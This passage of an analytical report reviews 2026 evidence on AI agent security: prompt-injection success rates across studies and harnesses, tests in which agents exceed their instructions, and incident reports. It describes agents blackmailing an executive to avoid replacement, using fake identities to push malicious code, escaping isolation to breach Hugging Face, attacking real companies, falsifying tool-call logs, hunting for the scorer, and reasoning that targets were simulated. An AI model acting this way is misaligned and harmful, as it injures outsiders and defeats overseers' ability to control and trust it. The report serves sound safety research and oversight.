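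Differences between models were far larger, with rates from 0.4% for Claude Fable 5 to 49.7% for Amazon Nova Pro. But averaging over all the models hides some of the harness's effect. Across the nine similar configurations, a typical model's rate varied by about 10 percentage points, and Llama 4 Maverick's varied by 36.5. An operator who can't change the model could therefore still lower the rate by changing the harness, but would have to test that model in the new harness, because a harness's average across models is a poor guide to how a particular model behaves in it.

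### Why the results conflict

Some of the conflict arises because the studies' percentages count different things. The table shows results for four models that appear in more than one study. The figures from Chen and colleagues are for attacks by outsiders across all domains, and Liu and colleagues used a preview version of Gemini 2.5 Pro.

| Model | Dziemian and colleagues | Wang and colleagues | Liu and colleagues | Shaikh and Montaruli | Chen and colleagues |
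|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 1.0% | – | – | 14.5% | 25.2% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | – | 34.3% | 89.3% | – | – |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 8.5% | – | 98.0% | – | – |
| DeepSeek-R1 | – | 70.9% | 90.0% | 3.6% | – |

Sonnet 4.5's rates of 1% and 25% can both be correct because the studies counted different attacks. The competition counted every attempt, including the thousands that participants made while working out what to do, whereas Chen and colleagues used only attacks that had already worked on another model. The rates can therefore be used to compare models within a study, but not across studies.

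The results for DeepSeek-R1 are harder to explain. Wang and colleagues counted an attack as successful if the model produced the harmful tool call, while Shaikh and Montaruli required evidence that the harness had carried it out. A model that wrote its tool calls in a form the harness couldn't use would look vulnerable in the first study and safe in the second. But Liu and colleagues also required real effects and found a rate of 90%, using a different harness that may have suited the model better. If so, the 3.6% that Shaikh and Montaruli found for R1 reflects difficulty using tools more than resistance to attack.

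Where the attacker puts the text explains more of the conflict. In the finance tests, attacks through tool descriptions succeeded 47 to 55% of the time against GPT models in OpenAI's harness, while attacks that relied only on web pages and messages succeeded 1 to 4% of the time. Chen and colleagues suggest that the models treat a tool description as official documentation and a web page as outside information. The competition's attackers mostly wrote emails, files and web pages, so its results provide little evidence about attacks through tool descriptions. Wang and colleagues also found that almost no attacks written for tool outputs worked when moved into tool descriptions.

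Attacks also tend to succeed more often when the harmful action closely resembles the requested one. In finance, attacks that inflated the size of a trade the user had asked for succeeded 40.7% of the time, averaged over nine agents. Attacks that tried to sell the whole portfolio and transfer the money out succeeded only 3.2% of the time. Wang and colleagues likewise found that attacks that altered a detail of a requested action tended to work better than those that added a new action. An email assistant may therefore refuse to send the payroll to a stranger but still pay a genuine invoice into the wrong account. Greater general skill gives little protection against such altered details unless the model or the harness checks each one against the original request.

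Training seems to explain much of the remaining difference, including whether newer models do better. In the tests by Shaikh and Montaruli, the success rate against Claude Sonnet fell from 14.5% for version 4.5 to 1.9% for version 5. That is more than a sevenfold fall between models released less than a year apart, close to the eightfold yearly improvement that much longer tasks could require. But the tests used a fixed set of attacks, many of them based on published techniques that Anthropic could have trained against. The success rate against Mistral Large rose from 21.6% for version 2 to 43.7% for version 3.

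OpenAI's models also improved. In OpenClaw, outsiders' attacks succeeded 35.6% of the time against GPT-5.2 and 17.7% of the time against GPT-5.5, a model released four months later that also completed more ordinary tasks. The choice of attacks could explain some of this drop, because the automated attacker practised on a model more closely related to GPT-5.2 than to GPT-5.5.

The improvement is smaller in some other comparisons. *Trojan Horse* (2026) plants hostile instructions in code repositories, the shared folders where programmers keep their projects. In its tests of the GPT-5.6 family, attempts to steal data succeeded in 51 of 74 cases with Luna and 42 of 74 with Sol, a difference that could be due to chance. Developers' own reports, such as Anthropic's record benchmark result for Mythos 5, are more encouraging. But developers choose which results to publish, and one benchmark would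 not cover every place where an attacker can put text.

It is also unclear whether reasoning makes models harder to hijack. It made Qwen3 more vulnerable to hostile tool descriptions, but when Dziemian and colleagues replayed attacks from the competition against Kimi K2, 30% succeeded with reasoning and 35% without. Reasoning could help a model detect an attack or work out how to follow the attacker's instructions, depending on what its developer trained it to do. The organisers turned reasoning off for most models in the competition, so their main results can't show whether it helps.

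An agent may recognise an attack and still follow it, which the 0.5% failure rate of the best agent of its day does not show. In Shaikh and Montaruli's tests, attacks succeeded 10 times against Claude Sonnet 5. In four of those cases, the model described the text as a prompt injection and then made the harmful call anyway. A monitor that checked only whether the model had noticed the attack would have counted these four cases as successful defences.

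### Capability and completed harm

A more capable agent may be no easier to hijack but still do more damage once an attacker controls it. Sun and Zhang (2026) tested this in *When Coding Agents Get Arms* with coding agents that control a robot arm. They ran three recent OpenAI models in the company's Codex harness on 36 simulated tasks, testing one of the models, GPT-6 Astra, at three levels of reasoning effort.

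As Astra's effort level increased, the share of tasks that ended in an unsafe outcome rose from 72% to 75% and then 94%. The paper calls this share an attack success rate, but many of the tasks had no attacker. In some, the user made an innocent request, such as wiping a power strip with a wet cloth, that was dangerous because of the surroundings. In others, the user deliberately asked for something harmful.

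For prompt injection alone, attacks succeeded in 10 of 11 cases at low effort, 9 at medium and 10 at high. With only 11 cases and success rates this close to 100%, the study was unlikely to detect whether more effort makes an agent easier or harder to hijack. In one type of attack, an email falsely states that a joint of the robot can turn only 40 degrees, and the agent lowers the limit in the settings from 320 to 40, where it stays for later tasks.

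The rise came from the other tasks. No model refused any of them or asked for confirmation, so an agent avoided an unsafe outcome only when it failed to carry out the task. Astra completed half of the requests from malicious users at low effort and all of them at high effort. Sun and Zhang conclude that better control of the robot increases the danger unless safety awareness improves at the same pace. Their tests support this for agents that never refuse, but if an agent does refuse, extra skill might also make it better at recognising the danger.

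An agent's lack of skill is unreliable protection, because causing harm can be easier than doing the job. In the finance tests by Chen and colleagues, OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B failed 87% of ordinary tasks but still carried out 34% of outsiders' attacks. An agent must get many steps right to review a portfolio, but it can make a bad trade in one. More skill mainly enables harms that need many steps, such as finding the right files, copying them and covering the traces.

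## Experiments in which agents exceed their instructions without an attacker

An agent can exceed its instructions even when nobody is trying to hijack it. Researchers test for this by giving an agent a legitimate task, leaving open a way to complete it that the instructions forbid or don't cover, and counting how often the agent uses it. For example, testers could give the email assistant an invoice from a supplier missing from the approved list, leave the list editable, and count how often the assistant edits the list instead of reporting the problem.

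In 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, published two studies of agents that exceeded their instructions without an attacker's involvement. In both, some agents attacked people who had nothing to do with the task. In the second, a new OpenAI model did this much more often than its predecessors, but it is unclear how much of the increase came from a greater tendency to break limits.

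### Ability, tendency and opportunity

The share of runs that end in a violation is:

V = O × T × A

Opportunity (O) is the share of runs in which the forbidden route is open, tendency (T) is the share of those runs in which the agent tries it, and ability (A) is the share of attempts that succeed. Suppose the route is open in all 100 runs of a test. An old model tries it 40 times and succeeds 10 times, while a new model tries it 20 times and succeeds 18 times. Violations rise from 10% to 18% of runs, although the tendency has halved.

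The remedy depends on why an agent exceeds its instructions. Training and clearer instructions can reduce its tendency to do so, and narrower permissions reduce its opportunity. Its ability is hard to reduce without making it less useful. To separate the three causes, testers can give every model the same opportunity, record failed attempts as well as successes, and measure ability by assigning the forbidden action as the task. The separation is never perfect, because a weak model may not notice that a forbidden action is possible and so never try it.

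AISI published an ability test of this sort in December 2026. It asked models to take control of part of a simulated company network that had strong defences and no planted weakness. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 completed runs, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded, as Mathur reports in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*. A setup error made the test easier than AISI intended, and no human defenders were watching the network, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026). Even so, the gap between generations is large. But breaking in was the assigned task, so the test did not measure whether the Astra models would do it unasked. AISI had also turned the internet off, so the agents had no opportunity to attack outsiders.

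### The 2025 blackmail test

*Agentic Misalignment* (Lynch, Wright and colleagues at Anthropic, 2025) reports an influential early test of what agents tend to do. The researchers gave 16 models from several developers an ordinary business goal and access to a fictional company's email. The emails showed that an executive was having an affair and planned to replace the agent that afternoon. Many of the models threatened to expose the affair unless he cancelled the replacement. Claude Opus 4 did so in 96% of runs.

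The common objection is that the scenario was contrived. It left the agent few other ways to avoid replacement, and it presented a damaging secret alongside a motive for using it. The researchers acknowledged both problems and said they knew of no such case in real use. The 96% figure therefore shows that a model can resort to blackmail under strong pressure, but it doesn't measure how often an office assistant would.

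Later tests were much less contrived. In AISI's studies, some agents deceived people to finish a difficult technical task, even though they faced no threat of replacement and had no planted secret to find.

### Runs on the open internet

AISI's *Incident Report* covers 122 runs in July 2026, in which seven models tried to break into simulated networks and retrieve protected data. To measure the agents' ability, AISI gave them internet access and switched off the developers' cyber classifiers, filters that block dangerous hacking activity. AISI learned what else the agents had done only after its security staff noticed unusual data leaving a test system.

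AISI counted 19 actions outside the limits of the task. They came from 10 runs.

| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned actions | Unsanctioned actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 17 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 | 2 |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0 |

In the most serious case, Mythos 5 tried to insert malicious code into a real open-source project and used fake identities to pressure its maintainer into approving the code. The maintainer refused, and AISI found no evidence of real-world harm. Nobody had instructed the agent to deceive anyone, and AISI concluded that the deception was a by-product of pursuing its task.

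Mythos 5 exceeded its limits in 21% of its runs and Sol in 3%. A gap this large would arise by chance only about 2% of the time if the runs were independent, but they were not, because one agent left public messages and accounts that later agents found and used. Most of the 19 actions were also part of one agent's sustained effort, so the total is weak evidence of how many agents would start such an effort on their own.

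The lack of violations by the other five models is also weak evidence. They averaged about nine runs each, and a model that misbehaves in a quarter of its runs would still have a 7.5% chance of completing nine without a violation.

In some of the runs, an error in the prompt implied that no permitted solution existed. AISI thinks near-impossible tasks push models towards breaking rules, but some agents broke them even when they had everything they needed for the intended solution. Ordinary work can create similar pressure, for example when a manager tells the assistant to pay an invoice that its permissions don't cover. A week before it discovered the incident, AISI reported that it had found cheating, a milder form of rule-breaking, in all of its cyber capability evaluations.

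### The September simulation

AISI then built a test specifically for this behaviour. *Evaluating Whether GPT-6 Astra Performs Unsanctioned Supply-Chain Attacks* (Souly, Fronsdal et al., 2026) describes 100 simulated scenarios, each run five times. The agent had to solve a hacking challenge on a list of permitted networks, and internet access appeared to have been left on by accident. Another model, usually Claude Opus 5, produced the responses of the computers and people that the agent contacted.

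Most scenarios began with a summary of earlier failed attempts, like those a harness writes when a long task exceeds the model's context. One summary described more than 19 hours of work without progress, and none suggested attacking outside software.

Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026) reports that a pre-release version of GPT-6 Astra carried out complete supply-chain attacks in 29.2% of runs, and GPT-5.6 Sol in 6.3%. GPT-5.5 carried out none, but AISI tested it on only some of the scenarios. An attack counted as complete if the agent tried to deliver malicious code to an outside project, even if the simulated maintainer blocked it. AISI had again switched off the cyber classifiers.

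The researchers designed the scenarios to provoke this behaviour, so 29.2% does not estimate how often Astra would attack outsiders in ordinary use. The ten scenarios that had provoked Astra most often in early testing raised the overall rate only slightly. In those scenarios, 26 of 50 runs ended in a complete attack, but without them the rate would still be about 27%.

### More able or more willing

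If tasks become much longer, the chance of a violation per action might have to fall about eightfold in a year. But the rate of complete attacks rose across these three OpenAI models.

Some of this rise probably reflects greater ability. Souly and colleagues note that many runs stopped partway because the agent got stuck setting up an identity and used up its budget. A less able model would get stuck more often, even if it attempted the attack just as often. Sol was also far less able than Astra in the December test, though that test covered a different kind of hacking. The first step that affects an outsider is therefore a better measure of a model's tendency to attack than a completed attack.

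According to OpenAI, its tests suggest that Astra is less likely overall than Sol to violate security and safety restrictions. Socket's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* quotes company figures in which Sol went beyond its authorised target 48% of the time and Astra 0%.

Both sets of results could be right, because training can remove a behaviour in situations that resemble the training but not in others. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) similarly cautions, in a change log, that an absence of observed failures does not establish reliability across settings. A company whose agent does work unlike either test can't tell which result better predicts how its agent will behave.

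Replays give clearer evidence about tendency. Anthropic restarted several models from the same point in the record of the July attack, giving them all the same opportunity. Mythos 5 began the attack in 83% of replays and three other models in 0 to 13%, as Kumari reports in *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test*. Starting an attack takes less skill than completing one, so most of this difference is probably due to tendency. The 83% applies only to runs that reach that point, not to all runs. The comparison may also favour the other models, because they were continuing work that Mythos 5 had begun and might never have reached that point themselves.

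### How the testers worded the limits

According to OpenAI, the July prompt listed the networks that agents were allowed to attack and several systems that they were not. It included no instruction to leave the rest of the internet alone or to avoid deceiving people. AISI says that such instructions had not seemed necessary for models with alignment training. A human security tester would probably have understood without being told that a stranger's software was off limits.

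To test how much the wording mattered, Souly and colleagues added a sentence saying that anything not listed as in scope was out of scope. In the ten most provocative scenarios, complete attacks by Astra fell from 26 of 50 runs (52%) to 4 of 49 (8%). That is a large reduction, and any operator can add the same sentence. With so few runs, however, the true rate after the change could be anywhere from about 2% to 20%, and the four remaining attacks broke an explicit rule. Unclear wording also doesn't fully explain the earlier attacks, because Astra sometimes attacked a target after classifying it as out of scope in its own reasoning.

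A clear rule may work better than a warning about harm. In follow-up experiments in October, AISI edited the summary given to Mythos 5 to say that its target was a real person unconnected with the test. The attack rate did not fall, according to The Indian Express' *UK's AI safety institute finds Mythos 5 kept targeting real people*. The rule and the warning were tested on different models, so this comparison is tentative.

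Astra also asked permission for a specific action in 82% of runs across the ten scenarios, while Sol and GPT-5.5 never did. The harness answered every question with the same automatic message, which told the agent to proceed using its best judgement. Astra treated this reply as permission in 44% of runs, sometimes after noting that the message was probably automated.

Operators would want an agent to ask before acting, but asking protects nobody if the harness always replies "proceed". An operator could have the harness refuse by default, or pause the agent until a person replies. Souly and colleagues used the same reply throughout, so their results don't show how many attacks either change would prevent.

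### Agents that recognise a test

If an agent attacks a simulated person only because it has worked out that the person isn't real, the test exaggerates the danger. Astra often reasoned about whether its surroundings were simulated, correctly pointed out some errors in the simulation, and sometimes cited them as a reason to attack. It raised such doubts more often than the older models. Souly and colleagues think these doubts could explain some of Astra's attacks, and perhaps part of the rise in attacks from Sol to Astra.

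Recognising a test can also make a model look safer than it is. In the 2025 blackmail experiment, Claude Opus 4 blackmailed in 55.1% of the runs in which it stated that the scenario was real, and in 6.5% of those in which it stated that it was being tested. Since recognising a test can make a model look either safer or less safe, testers can't correct for it by always adjusting their results in the same direction.

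A model's stated reason may not be what caused its behaviour. Astra once miscounted a 64-character string as 63 characters and took the apparently missing character as a sign that its surroundings were fake. Unbiased mistakes should sometimes lead a model to treat a simulated target as real. The Indian Express reports that AISI found no such mistakes by Mythos 5, whose incorrect justifications always implied that the target was simulated. AISI calls this motivated reasoning, meaning reasoning biased towards a conclusion that lets the model continue.

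Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, asked Mythos 5 about the situations in which it attacked. It often attacked even where it had said that this would harm real people. They found similar results in models from other developers. They recommend that evaluators treat harmful behaviour as important evidence even when a model's reasoning describes the setting as simulated.

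This advice is sensible because an agent can also be wrong about being in a test. Anthropic reports four incidents during outside evaluations in which Claude had been told it was in a simulation but was connected to the internet.

Some newer models behaved better than Mythos 5, but AISI and Anthropic disagree on whether this was because they were better trained or because they recognised the test, according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026). Until researchers can tell these explanations apart, a falling violation rate is only weak evidence that agents have become more trustworthy.

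### Tests without safeguards

Willison, a software developer who writes about AI, found the July attacks entirely unsurprising because AISI had allowed internet access and disabled the classifiers. AISI agrees that developers don't release models to the public in this state. But these conditions mainly explain how the attacks were possible, not why Mythos 5 began the attack so much more often than other models when Anthropic replayed the same situation.

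Another good reason to test without safeguards is to measure how much the safeguards have to stop. The share of runs in which an attack gets through a filter is the share in which the agent attacks, multiplied by the share of attacks the filter misses. To keep this below 0.1% in AISI's September scenarios, a filter would have to block about 98.4% of Sol's attacks and 99.7% of Astra's. If a developer replaced Sol with Astra and left the filter unchanged, about 4.6 times as many attacks would get through.

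This assumes that the filter recognises both models' attacks equally well, which may be too generous. According to Help Net Security, AISI warns that isolation and monitoring could become less reliable as models get better at escaping and harder to oversee.

Souly and colleagues think that OpenAI's safeguards would probably have blocked much of what they saw, but they did not run the scenarios with the safeguards on. An operator would need to know how often its agent exceeds its limits in the kind of work it does, and how many of those violations its safeguards stop. These studies give the company with the email assistant neither number, because they test hacking tasks. A filter designed to block cyberattacks might not flag an assistant that adds a supplier to a spreadsheet.

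## What the incident reports of 2026 show

Testers choose the situations in an experiment, so they can miss failures they didn't think to look for. Incident reports describe what agents did when real controls failed. In several of the best-documented cases of 2026, developers were measuring how well their models could hack, and the organisations harmed had no part in the tests.

### The Hugging Face breach

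In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets for other developers. OpenAI published a technical report on the breach in August. After six days at OpenAI's offices, two METR staff and a researcher from Redwood Research, an AI safety nonprofit, published a separate account, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026).

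The agents were working on ExploitGym, a benchmark in which an agent must build a working attack on a program with a known vulnerability. The agent proves that the attack works by retrieving a secret string, called the flag. The instructions stated that getting the flag any other way would count as a failure. Some of the tasks were unintentionally impossible. OpenAI reports that no model has ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks. Like AISI in its tests, OpenAI had switched off the cyber classifiers. It had also given some agents enough budget to run for days.

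OpenAI meant to isolate the agents from the internet and from one another, but they all had access to the same internal service for installing software. Agents found a way to leave messages for each other on the service, and then to reach the internet through it.

Between 8 and 13 July, about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on the main message board, according to Wijk and colleagues. Many of them seem to have gone there because their tasks were impossible. Unsolved tasks made up 22% of the benchmark but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board.

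On 10 July, an agent found working Hugging Face credentials that users had exposed online, and posted them. About 700 agents later joined the attack. Roughly 95% of the agents ran on a research model that OpenAI had trained for persistence and teamwork and did not intend to release, and the rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol. They ran commands on 41 of Hugging Face's servers and downloaded four private code repositories. They got from the first server to administrator-level access across several groups of machines in less than 13 hours. Hugging Face found no sign that they had altered its public models or datasets, as *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face* reports.

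Of the 533 agents already using the board before the attack, over 90% quickly joined in, because one agent's discovery was immediately available to all the others. Some risked failing their own tasks by running experiments to get information for the group. Formulas that treat violations as independent describe this behavior badly, and tests of single agents could easily have missed it, as with Microsoft's network of agents.

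### What the agents were looking for

OpenAI's report says the agents were trying to cheat by finding solutions online. Fortune (2026) had given a similar explanation in July. Wijk and colleagues think the main aim was to learn how the benchmark's automatic scorer worked.

Their explanation fits the order of events better. Within hours of setting up the board, the agents had worked out how to compute the flags, so they already had the answers. But they had read the benchmark's published description, and in their written reasoning they assumed that the scorer would check how they had obtained the flag. They attacked another company to look for clues about this check. OpenAI had not set one up, so the agents could have got full marks by submitting the flags they had.

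The evidence on motive is mixed, however. Among 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour, 97 mentioned information about the scorer and 89 mentioned solutions or records of earlier attempts. Information about the scorer was the main motive for about 60%, and solutions or records for about 30%. An AI system made these classifications, and the investigators had no time to check them in detail. The distinction still matters for prevention, because keeping answers off the internet removes the temptation for an agent that wants answers but does little about one that is investigating the scorer.

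The agents recognised their limits and crossed them anyway, as GPT-6 Astra did in some of AISI's simulated scenarios. One agent wrote in its reasoning, "The user only authorizes target server, not HF infra." Wijk and colleagues found no agent in the samples they examined that had concluded the attack was part of its task. Clearly worded limits therefore cannot be the only protection.

Training probably contributed to the breach. OpenAI reviewed earlier training runs and found that some had rewarded cheating. In one task, an agent had to recreate a software library without seeing the original. It found a way to reach the original, copied it and received the reward. During part of one training run used to produce the research model, agents increasingly probed systems outside their task. Reward is therefore a plausible cause, but the increase in probing isn't enough to determine how much reward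 contributed.

### Warnings, detection and response

OpenAI had several warnings. In May, an internal team noticed agents exchanging messages and reaching the internet without permission. On 27 June, a security alert led staff to an ExploitGym run in which agents were using the shared service as a message board, and the on-call responders advised that staff did not need to stop it. On 5 July, after an outage, responders found that agents had gained administrator control of the service. The responders rebuilt it, blocked the routes they knew about and let testing resume on 7 July, but agents reached the internet again the next day.

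Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes a failure to act on warnings. OpenAI concedes that, in hindsight, some of the warnings could have triggered an earlier response. OpenAI also says the leaders responsible for incident response did not know how significant the messages between agents were.

Hugging Face cut off the agents' access on 13 July. It disclosed the attack on 16 July and reported it to law enforcement without knowing who was responsible, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. OpenAI's own alert came on 19 July and concerned different activity, inside its network. OpenAI connected the two on 20 July, nine days after its agents first ran commands on Hugging Face's servers.

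OpenAI then stopped the evaluation and rebuilt the affected systems. By 25 July, it had halted all training and use of the research model. It also extended automated monitoring of agents' written reasoning, which it says would have paged its security team more than a day before the breach. In preliminary tests, running the agents with OpenAI's production harness and instructions reduced their tendency to compromise infrastructure by a factor of more than 100.

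A reduction that large would far exceed the eightfold yearly improvement that longer tasks could require. But OpenAI ran the tests itself, after the event, on a failure it already understood. Better alerts also address only part of the problem, because the alert on 27 June worked and people decided to let the run continue.

The independent investigation has limits too. OpenAI set its scope, which left out how well the safeguards had worked and how the behaviour arose in training. OpenAI could also remove confidential information from the published report. The investigators had over a thousand very long transcripts, so they relied on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved, to read them. In about 7% of the transcripts, agents had falsified records of tool calls. All the cases the investigators found were small and obvious tests, but they show that an operator should keep an agent's log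 where the agent can't change it. A full inquiry would also trace the behaviour to particular training runs and check whether the planned fixes address it. According to The Decoder, METR acknowledges that this could take weeks or months.

### Anthropic's four incidents

OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to search its own records. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes cases in which Claude models broke into the systems of three organisations. The models were attempting hacking exercises built by Irregular, a company that runs evaluations for AI developers. According to the prompt, the environment was a simulation with no internet access, but the internet was available because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular.

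In the first case, the fictional target had the same name as a real company's website. Claude Opus 4.7 attacked the real company in four runs and reached a database with several hundred rows of live data. In all four runs, it eventually recognised in its reasoning that the system was real but carried on.

In the second, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package on a public site. The package was available for about an hour and ran on 15 real systems, including one that belonged to a security company. Mythos 5 then used that company's credentials to get further into its systems. Early in the run, the model had reasoned that publishing the package would be "NOT okay" on the real internet, but it then convinced itself that it was in a simulation, partly because the systems gave the year as 2026.

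In the third, an internal research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application. It stopped when it concluded that the company was real.

Anthropic later found a fourth incident, from January 2026, involving an early version of Claude Opus 4.6. The July search had missed a set of transcripts from environments with internet access, and Anthropic came across them in August while preparing material for METR.

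Irregular's tests also produced incidents with Google's Gemini and a Meta model. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* reports that all four of Anthropic's cases arose in evaluations built by the same partner, and argues that the fault lies more in the supply chain for evaluations than in the four models. This persuasively explains how the models got the opportunity, but not why Opus 4.7 continued after recognising that the system was real while the research model stopped.

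### Causes, victims and delays

| Case | What gave the agent access | What it had been told | Who was harmed | Time until the developer knew |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's agents, July | Flaws in a shared service; exposed credentials | Use only the set vulnerability | Hugging Face, with limited misuse of other outside accounts | 9 days |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Misconfigured internet access | Simulation, no internet | A company with the fictional target's name | Up to nearly 4 months |
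| Claude Mythos 5 | Misconfigured internet access | Simulation, no internet | Owners of 15 systems, including a security company | Up to nearly 4 months |
| Anthropic's research model | Misconfigured internet access | Simulation, no internet | One company | Up to nearly 4 months |
| Early Claude Opus 4.6, January | Misconfigured internet access | No internet | Outside organisations | About 7 months |

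Anthropic considers its cases closer to an operational failure than to an alignment failure, because its models used an open connection and had been given false information. OpenAI's agents, by contrast, broke through controls and recognised that they were out of bounds. This contrast is fair but incomplete, because in five of the six runs that Anthropic disclosed in July, the model either continued after recognising a real system or reasoned its way from the correct conclusion to a wrong one. Anthropic says that the effort Mythos 5 put into publishing the package fell short of ideal behaviour. It also notes that its newest model behaved best, but rightly cautions that three isolated cases are not a controlled comparison.

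Overly broad access made the OpenAI case worse. Until the rebuild in early July, many test runs shared one set of credentials for the software service, and in late June agents used them to obtain administrator powers. Narrower permissions would have given agents less access to exploit, though the flaws in the service would have remained.

The people harmed were outsiders who had not consented, so a developer that counts only its own losses when estimating expected harm would leave out most of the damage. The victims were also poorly placed to protect themselves. Neither of the two organisations that Anthropic had reached by the end of July had noticed the intrusion.

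Anthropic notified its partner and the victims three days after identifying the July cases, so nearly all the delay came before detection. Public bodies can also be notified late. The Australian government learned on 10 September that Medicare systems at Services Australia, the agency that administers the health scheme, had been accessed in June. For at least ten weeks, nobody in government could have warned patients or checked for misuse.

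### Six runs in 141,006

On 30 July, Anthropic reported three incidents in 141,006 evaluation runs, which is about 1 in 47,000. There were six affected runs, because four of them hit the same company. The reported figure of six incidents, or about 1 in 23,500, comes from the same post but counts affected runs. With only three incidents, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 1 in 16,000 to 1 in 228,000, even if the runs were independent.

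The denominator is also uncertain. Anthropic reviewed runs in which Claude could have obtained internet access, but its post does not state how many of them had an open connection. If few did, the low rate reflects a lack of opportunity more than the models' restraint. Goryachev (2026), who writes about AI on his own website, reports that when Anthropic recreated the misconfigured environment, Mythos 5 took harmful actions in 82% of runs. The fourth incident lay outside the original search and was found after a much wider scan, which covered 481 million transcripts according to The Next Web. Dividing four incidents by that number gives about 1 in 120 million, which would be reassuring only if all those transcripts had offered a similar opportunity.

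A low rate can still produce many incidents. If 1 in 23,500 runs had a breach, a developer that ran a million such evaluations would expect about 43 runs with a breach. That rate doesn't apply to an email assistant, because nobody asks it to hack anything. But if an assistant that handled 200 tasks a day seriously exceeded its limits at the same rate, its operator could expect about three serious violations a year. The chance of at least one would be about 96% if the tasks were independent.

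If the number of tasks then grew eightfold, the violation rate would have to fall to about 1 in 188,000 to keep the number of violations the same. Showing a rate that low with 95% confidence would take about 564,000 independent tasks without a violation, four times the number of runs that Anthropic reviewed in July.

### Which incidents become public

Few incident reports come with a denominator, and even the number of incidents depends on who is counting. OECD's *Anthropic AI Models Breach Security During Testing, Prompting Safety Overhaul* (2026) covers the three July cases in a single entry. The AI Incident Database (2026), which collects public reports of harm from AI, gives each case its own entry. It dates all three to 30 July, the day of the announcement, because Anthropic did not say when each one happened. A chart based on those dates would show incidents that took place over months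 as a cluster on one day.

Developers that search their records and publish the results also look worse than those that do neither. METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* includes 24 cases from public sources, 21 of them from Anthropic's system cards. The simpler explanation is that Anthropic usually describes such cases in detail, though it could also be that Claude misbehaves more than other models. METR also included 18 cases from its own evaluations, which it chose as the most interesting of more than 100.

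The first description of an incident can also change. Dubach notes in *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* that OpenAI later updated its description of the breach to include the limited use of four accounts on outside services. He sees dated corrections as a strength because they let readers tell what a company knew and when. After the first two announcements, the law firm Lowenstein Sandler concluded that two disclosures in nine days do not establish an industry pattern, but that the risk is no longer hypothetical.

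### The Agent Incident Registry

*The Agent Incident Registry* (Kumar, HN and colleagues, 2026) is the most careful attempt to collect such cases. It contains 487 records, after duplicates were merged, of events disclosed between 2022 and 5 September 2026. They come from a search of 17 kinds of source, including incident databases, security advisories, court records and the press. Each record needs a source and a supporting word-for-word quotation. The registry separates realised harm, in which a real party suffered a consequence, from a demonstration that harm was possible. Replit's deleted database counts as realised harm, and EchoLeak as a demonstration, because nobody documented harm to a customer in the EchoLeak case.

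| How the event became public | Records | With realised harm |
|---|---|---|
| Attack or attempt in real use | 110 | 92 |
| Failure with no attacker | 92 | 87 |
| Vulnerability disclosed to a vendor or the public | 199 | 2 |
| Research demonstration | 86 | 3 |

In 336 of the records, a generative AI system took the action, and 81 of these (24%) involved realised harm. This share depends mainly on how many vulnerabilities researchers publish, since those records almost never involve harm, so it does not show how often agent failures hurt people. When Kumar and colleagues removed the ten websites that supplied the most records, the share rose to 40%.

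The registry can't settle whether risk grows with autonomy, as Mitchell and colleagues argue. Realised harm appears in 8% of records for assistants and 54% of those for fully autonomous systems, but the two groups contain different kinds of records. Most of the records for assistants are disclosed vulnerabilities, while more than half of those for fully autonomous systems are real attacks or accidents. In the full catalogue, after adjusting for this mix, the shares are 42% for assistants and 45% for fully autonomous systems.

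The registry is more useful for finding gaps in tests. Of the 81 cases of realised harm in which a generative system acted, 34 (42%) had no attacker. Kumar and colleagues compared the registry with InjecAgent, a benchmark of 1,054 prompt-injection cases. Its cases all involve an attacker and cover only three of the registry's 12 types of system. The benchmark therefore doesn't test whether an agent would, for example, delete a live database without being attacked.

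The registry's classifications deserve some caution. One person made or settled the initial labels, and a second person, who could see those decisions, checked them, so nobody measured how often two people would independently agree. The researchers also disclose that their employer sells security products for agents.

Operators most want to know which safeguards worked, but the public record contains little evidence about this. In 390 of the 487 records, the sources do not show how the controls performed, and no record establishes how much access the agent's tools gave it. People also seldom report a control that worked. If an approved-payments list stopped a fraudulent transfer, the incident would probably never appear in the registry, though it might if the list failed.

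## Surveys of deployed agents and of what their makers disclose

Incident reports seldom show how well an agent's controls worked, so a company choosing an email assistant would also want to see the developer's own test results. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) examined the public documentation of 30 leading agents as it stood at the end of 2025. It found no results from the developer's own safety tests for 25 of them, and no information about tests by outsiders for 23.

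### How the researchers chose and described the agents

The researchers used language models with web search to find 95 candidates, then made the final selection themselves. An agent had to make at least three tool calls on its own, choose its tools, be able to change things as well as read them, and handle a range of tasks. It also had to be open to the public and usable without programming skills. It needed strong public interest, a developer worth at least $1 billion, or a developer involved in one of several industry initiatives.

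Twelve of the 30 are chat applications with tools, such as Claude Code. Five operate a web browser or a device, such as Perplexity's Comet. The other 13 are platforms on which businesses build their own agents, such as Microsoft Copilot Studio. The email assistant would probably belong to this last group.

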